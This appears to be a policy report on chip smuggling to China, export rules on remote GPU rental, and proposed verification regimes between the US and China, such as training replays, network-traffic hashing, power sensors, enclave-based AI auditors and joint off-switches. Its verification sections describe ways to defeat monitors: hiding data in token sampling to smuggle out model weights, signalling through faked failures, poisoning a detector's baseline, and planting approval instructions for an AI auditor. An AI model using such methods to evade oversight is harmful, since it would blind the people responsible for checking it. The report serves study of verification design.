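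Two cases account for 89 percent of the first method's alleged total. One is the alleged diversion of Super Micro servers, $510 million worth of which reached China in April and May 2025 alone, according to the indictment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. In a late 2025 audit, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of them.

The Megaspeed evidence has become more confusing since Epoch published its estimate in April. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) reports that Nvidia later said it had found "substantially" all the chips in other warehouses. But two of the eight data-center operators that Nvidia said it had visited told reporters they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Without Megaspeed's chips, the alleged total would fall to 171,000. Epoch's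 estimate would fall by a smaller proportion, because it already allowed for the possibility that none of those chips had reached China.

Other estimates are similar. CNAS (2025) estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and a ChinaTalk analyst estimated a cumulative total of 452,000 H100 equivalents. These estimates are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker evidence. The ChinaTalk analyst started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch's second method borrows from the CNAS model.

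Customs records provide a more independent check. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. If the $3.2 billion gap consisted entirely of AI servers, it would represent about 130,000 to 180,000 H100 equivalents at the prices in Epoch's list of cases. Malaysia is only one route. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) also traced restricted chips to Chinese universities.

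Nvidia long denied that anyone was smuggling its best chips to China. On December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed it was happening. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public acknowledgment. Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company seemed unwilling to let inspectors look inside some boxes. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that he maintained Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it believed would divert them. Huang had good commercial reasons not to acknowledge the smuggling, so his testimony is strong evidence that it occurs, though it doesn't help much in choosing between 290,000 chips and 1.6 million.

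These figures all concern China. Its companies have far more money and better contacts than a terrorist group, but a terrorist group needs far fewer chips. If one in 10,000 of the smuggled chips ended up with such a group, it would have 66, enough to run two copies of M4.

A rogue actor could also buy chips from the dealers that supply Chinese companies. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of restricted chips in China, many selling dozens a month. Epoch's list of cases includes a college student with six chips. Chinese law does not forbid this trade, so dealers have little reason to ask who their customers are.

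The biggest schemes are easier to spot. Grunewald notes that in most of them, a little-known company orders far more chips than it has any obvious use for. One Bangkok firm reportedly received servers that would need over 100 megawatts, in a country with a total data-center capacity of a few hundred megawatts. An order for three servers would not stand out like this.

### Renting chips abroad

Customers can use chips without smuggling them by renting them over the internet. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips legally in other countries if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China. Megaspeed, for example, rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba. Grunewald estimates that rented and smuggled chips together are almost half of the AI compute available to China. ChinaTalk estimates China's total supply, including rented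 chips, at about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

A U.S. rule that took effect on November 19 restricts these rentals. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know their chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies from China or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might divert them.

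The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a score of about 15,840 (1,980 × 8), so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, so a provider can't stay under the limit by splitting a big customer's work among them.

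This threshold suits the rule's purpose, which BIS (2026) describes as preventing customers from using remote access to get around restrictions on shipping chips. But it is much too high to catch a small group, since 24 H100s would use only 3 percent of the allowance. Sanctions already forbid American companies from serving terrorists, but a cloud provider that doesn't verify its customers' identities may never know that it is serving them. For small rentals, identity checks would therefore be more useful than knowing where the chips are.

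The same rule formally removed an export-control category that the Biden administration had created for certain model weights in January 2025 and that the Trump administration had declined to enforce. American policy is becoming stricter about large amounts of hardware while placing fewer restrictions on weights, which are what a small group most needs.

### China as partner and target

Hendrycks and colleagues want China's help against rogue actors, but their example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that illegally sends its chips to China. The same system of inspectors and registers would have to keep chips away from China and be one that China is willing to join.

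American politicians mostly discuss chip controls as a way to stay ahead of China. At the December hearing, the committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, described a race that the United States must not lose and said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, focused on the Chinese military. Neither senator cited terrorists as a reason for controls.

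The United States is less strict about chip sales to China than to terrorist groups, however. Baker McKenzie reports that since January 2026, BIS has reviewed some sales to China case by case, including sales of Nvidia's H200, instead of presuming they should be denied. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under this policy.

The paper cites the Nunn–Lugar program as its precedent for cooperation. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left behind nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and governments that could barely afford to guard them. Through the program, the United States paid to dismantle missiles, improve security at storage sites and destroy chemical weapons. It also helped Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that adversaries will cooperate out of self-preservation.

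That lesson is sound, but the circumstances were unusually favorable. Russia needed the money, unlike China. Washington was also helping Russia guard material Russia already owned, whereas it is trying to stop China from getting more chips. Even in Russia, the arrangement broke down as relations worsened. Moscow let the main agreement expire in 2013 and ended most joint work on nuclear security after annexing Crimea in 2014.

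China would also have good reason to keep its chip register secret or leave smuggled chips out of it. If Epoch's central estimate is right, an accurate register would include hundreds of thousands of these chips, and American investigators could use their serial numbers to identify the sellers and close the smuggling routes. The United States could promise not to use the information that way, but Congress would probably object.

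China and the United States would be more likely to cooperate on measures that don't require China to reveal its own chip supply. Beijing could require gray-market dealers to record their customers and report suspicious ones, without accepting that American export controls are legitimate. It would have a security reason to do so, since terrorists with an expert AI virologist could start an epidemic in China as easily as anywhere else. A serious attack or a near miss would make both governments more aware of that danger. New American restrictions and further revelations about smuggling will probably make cooperation harder, because any shared effort will look like help for a rival.

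A ban on publishing the most dangerous model weights would be easier to monitor than the location of chips, because either government could download a published model and test it. The two governments would still have to agree on what counts as expert virology, and to test models before release, since a release could not be undone.

Such a ban would hurt Chinese companies more than it might seem. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations run the model on their own machines, spreading it far beyond Moonshot's. A shortage of chips can therefore give a company a reason to publish its weights. To the extent that American controls cause the shortage, they may encourage the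 releases that make chip tracking less useful against terrorists.

The United States has not accepted such a limit either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the US government considered and rejected a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026. The paper's proposal is much narrower and would leave most open models alone, but American officials would find it hard to ask Beijing for a restriction they had not imposed at home.

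## Inspections agreed between rivals

Spies and satellites can give a government a fair idea of how many chips a rival has, but they seldom reveal what those chips are computing. Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to agree to inspections that would supply this information, so that neither has to guess when deciding whether to sabotage the other. They see espionage and sabotage, which a state can carry out alone, as the start of a regime that could later include verification and "joint off-switches."

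### From spying to joint off-switches

Each step toward cooperation would answer different questions about a rival's data centers:

| Step | Does the site exist? | How many chips does it hold? | What are they computing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spying | Usually clear for large sites | Rough estimate | Unknown without a source inside |
| Declared sites | Only those the owner lists | The owner's figure | The owner's account |
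| Visits | Confirmed wherever inspectors may go | Confirmed for that day | Little evidence |
| Continuous monitoring | Already known | Confirmed between visits | Partial evidence, from instruments still in development |
| Joint off-switch | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence, but either side could stop it |

A declaration proves little by itself, since a state can leave sites out, but it makes cheating easier to recognize. If a state lists 20 large sites and a satellite finds another, its rival has evidence of a violation without learning what the extra site is computing.

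Visiting inspectors can count chips and compare the building with plans the owner submitted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* borrows the second check from the IAEA, which calls it design information verification. In a data center, it could reveal an undeclared room or cable. Between visits, cameras could show whether anyone had moved the chips.

Inspectors also need leads to sites that nobody has declared or photographed. Whistleblowers could provide these leads, even if a developer had split its work among fairly small sites. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons while running a huge secret program to make them. Western governments learned the program's true size only after its scientists began to defect in 1989.

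Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches without describing how they would work. One possibility is for chips to require a license to run, signed by both Washington and Beijing. Either government could then stop a data center by refusing to sign. This would be much safer than a missile strike, but it would stop only chips that both sides knew about, and neither government would readily let the other shut down the data centers its banks and hospitals rely on. A joint switch would be easier to accept if it covered only a few sites used for the largest training runs. Even then, the United States would give up more than China, because it has more of those sites.

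### The Open Skies Treaty

Hendrycks and colleagues compare openness between AI rivals to the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to photograph military forces. President Eisenhower proposed the idea to the Soviet Union in 1955, but Moscow rejected it as a cover for spying. NATO members and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the treaty in 1992. It took effect in 2002, and its members had flown more than 1,500 missions by 2020.

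Under the Open Skies Treaty, an inspecting country gave 72 hours' notice, and the host could not refuse a flight just because a site was sensitive. In return, the treaty limited image resolution to about 30 centimeters, and the host could examine the aircraft and its sensors beforehand and put its own people on board. AI inspections would need a similar bargain, in which each side can check the other's instruments and knows in advance how much they will reveal.

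The Open Skies Treaty broke down as relations between Washington and Moscow worsened. The United States accused Russia of restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border, and of refusing a flight over a military exercise in 2019. The United States left the treaty in November 2020, and Russia left in December 2021. The other members remain, although the treaty was mainly meant to reassure the two countries that left.

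The United States lost relatively little information by leaving the Open Skies Treaty, because its satellites could take better pictures. Inspections under an AI agreement would be harder to replace, since no satellite can show what a chip is computing. That would give both sides a stronger reason to preserve the agreement, but it would also make a withdrawal more alarming, because a state would lose sight of its rival's project just when the rival might be preparing to speed it up.

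### Rerunning parts of a training run

To check what a rival computes, inspectors would need to know whether its reports are accurate, whether the reported work follows the rules, and whether its chips have done any unreported work. Researchers have proposed different tools for checking each.

Developers already save copies of a model during training. They could also keep the code, the data and the order in which the model saw the data, and give inspectors a hash of each record. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that reveals almost nothing about the contents but changes if anyone alters them, so a developer couldn't secretly rewrite its records later. Inspectors would pick a few stretches of the run at random and repeat the training for each, starting from one saved copy and checking that the result matches the next. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*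 suggests running these checks in a data center that both sides trust.

Random checks can take fairly little effort. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 checks would have a 96 percent chance of catching an owner who falsified one record in a thousand. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are.

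Getting the same result twice is harder because the order in which chips add numbers slightly changes the rounding, and these differences can grow during training. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult in training systems built for speed, and mathematical proofs of correct computation as requiring too much computation for routine use on large models. Its method compares the adjustments made during training and tolerates small differences.

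*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines quick fingerprints of a model's behavior with occasional replays. The method can also show whether particular data went into the training. Liu and Sharma tested it on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, the largest of which was less than a thousandth the size of MiniMax's M4. They designed it to make scientific results more trustworthy, and a hostile government would probably try harder to defeat it than a careless researcher would.

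Even a perfect replay proves only that the developer carried out the run it reported. The developer could have used the same chips for a secret run the following week.

### Fingerprinting network traffic

Cankaya and colleagues propose catching unreported work by monitoring every cable between a data center and the outside world. A device would hash the data going in and out. Inspectors would receive only the hashes, while the owner kept the data. Inspectors could later pick hashes at random and require the owner to put the matching data into a sealed facility, which would rerun the work and check that the reported models had produced that data. An owner could still run a secret project, but would have trouble getting the results out of the building.

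Neither side would have to trust the other's electronics. An optical splitter, which has no electronics, would send part of the light in a cable down a second fiber, so that the owner could see exactly what the inspectors received. To prevent hidden messages, the device would also overwrite spare fields in each packet with random numbers that both sides had helped generate, and release packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing couldn't carry a code.

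The largest remaining leak is in the AI's answers. Models generate words partly at random, and reruns don't match perfectly, so an owner could hide about 0.1 bits in each token. A data center with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could send out 40 million hidden bits a second. At that rate, sending M4's compressed weights would take about three days. This worst case assumes that the owner uses every chip to serve customers and controls all the answers. Software that always gives the same output for the same input would reduce the leak. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek released such software in 2026, supposedly with little loss of speed.

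An owner could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the moment each answer broke off. This would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, far too few to steal a model, but in about two weeks it could carry a page of text, which might be enough to describe a better training method. That matters for an intelligence recursion, whose most valuable product may be ideas. Cankaya and colleagues say that detecting the secret work itself would take further checks inside the data center. They had not demonstrated the design in hardware when they published it in June 2026, but they expected a demonstration to cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

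### Measuring electric current

A sensor on a chip's power cable could provide one of those checks. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested one on a single Nvidia H200. The sensor first recorded the chip's current while it idled and served a small model. Software then raised an alarm whenever the current differed from those recordings, without having seen any examples of training. On a test day, it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary work, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

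If every chip at a site of 100,000 gave false alarms that often, inspectors would get more than 11,000 an hour. That figure is uncertain because it is based on a single false alarm. Inspectors could also ignore isolated alarms, since a frontier training run would use thousands of chips at once. Kimpson's test involved only one chip, so it can't show how well ignoring isolated alarms would work.

The method also depends on an honest initial recording. If the owner secretly ran some training while the inspectors made the recording, the software could learn to accept it. In one test, adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of ordinary work was enough to hide one kind of disguised training completely. Undisguised training would still have set off the alarm, so inspectors who tested the system with it would have thought the system worked.

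Kimpson also describes two other 2026 studies, in which software learned from examples how to recognize training. Accuracy was 97 and 98 percent under ordinary conditions, but in one study detection fell to 43 percent when training was disguised in a way that was new to the software.

To detect an intelligence recursion, inspectors would also have to learn what finished models were doing, because a recursion involves running them as well as training new ones.

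### AI inspectors

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AIs could read a developer's code and commands on site and report only whether the developer was building a forbidden model. A human inspector might remember a trade secret. Lawfare points out that both sides can examine a program in full and confirm that it keeps no information it doesn't need. OpenMined, a nonprofit, demonstrated mutual inspection of code with Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic. But an AI inspector would be harder to check than an ordinary program, because nobody can prove how a large model will behave by reading its weights.

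Several prototypes use a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that hides data even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. *Attestable Audits* (Beresford, 2025) proposed running safety tests in enclaves so that developers would not have to reveal their models or auditors their questions. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor in an enclave and lets it answer only yes or no. A developer could try to fool the auditor by hiding instructions in the code, such as an order to approve everything. A signed transcript would record the trick, but to find it someone would have to read the transcript, which could contain the secrets the system was meant to protect.

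*Double Blind Evals* (November 2026) describes a method that lets each party rebuild an enclave's software from public code and confirm that the enclave is running exactly that version. A flaw in any layer of the software could still break the protection.

Rivals would also have to trust the processor. The working draft *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that governments probably would not rely on commercial manufacturers to resist foreign governments, or even the manufacturers' own. China would have obvious reasons to distrust an enclave on an American chip. Nuclear arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

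The draft therefore proposes that each side repeat the checks on processors it trusts, inside a sealed facility, and compare the results. The design goal is for governments to be able to install the system on existing hardware within months, ideally for less than 1 percent of the hardware's cost. According to MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the same design could show whether a data center had run only approved models, which would help with a recursion. A failed check could mean cheating or a computer fault, so both sides would need to agree in advance on how to investigate failures.

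### How soon inspections could work

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concluded that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. This would require special-purpose hardware in the data centers and a mutually verified facility for confidential checks.

Companies have begun to build some of the parts these inspections would need. Amodo, a hardware firm, says in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that it is creating a pilot that monitors network traffic and reruns work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A rack holds a few dozen chips, while the Colossus 2 data center has at least 440,000. Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a test site where a government-funded team attacks the equipment and publishes what it finds, including failures. Both firms have an interest in describing their work favorably.

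Governments would not have to wait for all the verification technology to be ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that more access, such as physical inspections, can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors would then see more secrets, which a government might accept in a crisis but probably not routinely.

### The circularity objection

David Abecassis argues in MIRI's essay that the plan to get inspections by threatening sabotage is circular, because a state can't make a believable threat over a red line that it needs the inspections to monitor.

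Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can start with espionage and sabotage, which each state can carry out alone, and develop into international verification. They don't expect states to accept inspections without a strong reason, and they think the danger of sabotage is one.

Cold War arms control developed from spying to inspection. The American and Soviet agreements of 1972 had no on-site inspections. Each side watched the other's missiles by satellite and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Fifteen years later, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty let inspectors visit missile bases and monitor a factory gate around the clock. Satellites could count missile silos from the start, but they can't detect an intelligence recursion. The precedent therefore supports beginning with limits on large data centers and adding rules on what they compute once inspectors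 can check compliance.

A state can also see whether its rival refuses an inspection. Suppose an alarm has left a government 30 percent sure that its rival is making a bid for superintelligence, as in the earlier example, and that a rival making a bid would refuse inspection 80 percent of the time:

| Chance that an innocent rival refuses | Chance of a bid after a refusal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.07) = 77% |
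| 50% | 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.35) = 41% |

A state's refusal to allow an inspection is much stronger evidence of wrongdoing when innocent states have little to hide. Inspections that protect secrets would therefore make a demand for access more useful, even if the rival refused.

Abecassis's objection holds for threats over secret research, but it is weaker when a state demands to inspect a large data center it can already see. Hendrycks and Khoja's reply gives states a plausible place to start. But it does not show that threats would speed up cooperation, and sabotage can slow it. Iran restricted inspectors' access after the 2021 explosion at Natanz. A government that has just been attacked may suspect that inspectors are choosing targets for the next attack.

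### Proposals and talks in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo reports that the signatories included leading figures from all the major developers. The letter could encourage work on verification, but it does not bind any company or government.

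In November, Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlined American legislation that would require frontier labs to assess risks, undergo outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The government could block risky training, and labs might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

These would be domestic measures, as would the limits that OpenAI's leaders have urged labs to adopt, including limits on perplexity. Chinese officials could not confirm what evaluators had found inside an American lab. But domestic rules could make a treaty easier to carry out, because a government needs to be able to inspect its own companies before it can promise a rival much about them.

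Talks between Washington and Beijing could bind both countries, but neither has announced an agreement on inspections. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue took place as part of trade talks. During President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold further exchanges and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are very similar except that the American one uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term for AI in general. So its use does not mean that the talks are mainly about the kind of AI that MAIM is meant to prevent.

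Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen notes that neither side has explained how this will work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Compliance would also be unusually hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules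 on AI in weapons but is fairly optimistic about data centers.

The United States and China would both need stronger institutions to carry out inspections. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither government has a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier AI. They have also struggled to send suitable people to meetings. In Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Some Chinese scholars are interested in verification. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong urges scientists in both countries to develop independent checks that don't expose model weights, but warns that verification can't remove politics from the technology.

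A joint technical trial might be a realistic next step. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later both countries ratified a treaty limiting the size of underground tests. Amodo cites this experiment as an inspiration for its work. In an AI version, each side could try to cheat on a small cluster containing no secrets, to learn how well the instruments worked. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

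### Multi-sovereign MAIM

A more ambitious proposal, multi-sovereign MAIM, would put most of the computing power used for frontier AI under shared control. An international organization would concentrate it in a few secure facilities, coordinate AI development there and adjust the limits on capabilities over time. The organization and every member state could monitor and stop the work, through means ranging from collective off-switches to intervention by a single state in extreme cases. Dividing this power is partly meant to prevent anyone who took control of the organization from using its AI to dominate everyone else.

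Concentrating chips in shared facilities would make inspection much easier, because inspectors would have few sites to watch and a large cluster anywhere else would be a violation, whatever it was computing. The plan's supporters think ordinary inspections would become harder as algorithms improve and developers train models across many sites. Shared facilities would not completely solve that problem, because a state could still hide a smaller project.

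Supporters want countries such as France and Britain to form a coalition early, without waiting for the United States and China. Its members would announce in advance what kinds of AI development could lead them to intervene. That would give the coalition some influence, but it would have much less computing power to share than the United States, and its threats would raise the same doubts about credibility as other threats of sabotage.

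Giving every member an off-switch could also make the facilities unreliable. If each member independently had a 5 percent chance per year of stopping work by mistake or for political advantage, the chance of at least one stoppage in a year would be about 10 percent with two members and 64 percent with 20. Requiring any three of the 20 to agree would reduce that chance to about 8 percent, but then no state could be sure of stopping a project it feared.

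Shared control would be weakest if the facilities were all in one country. The host could expel the inspectors, disconnect the off-switches and keep the chips. Members could spread the facilities among rival countries to limit what any host could seize. They would need some way to punish a seizure or destroy the chips, so the plan would still depend on a threat of sabotage.
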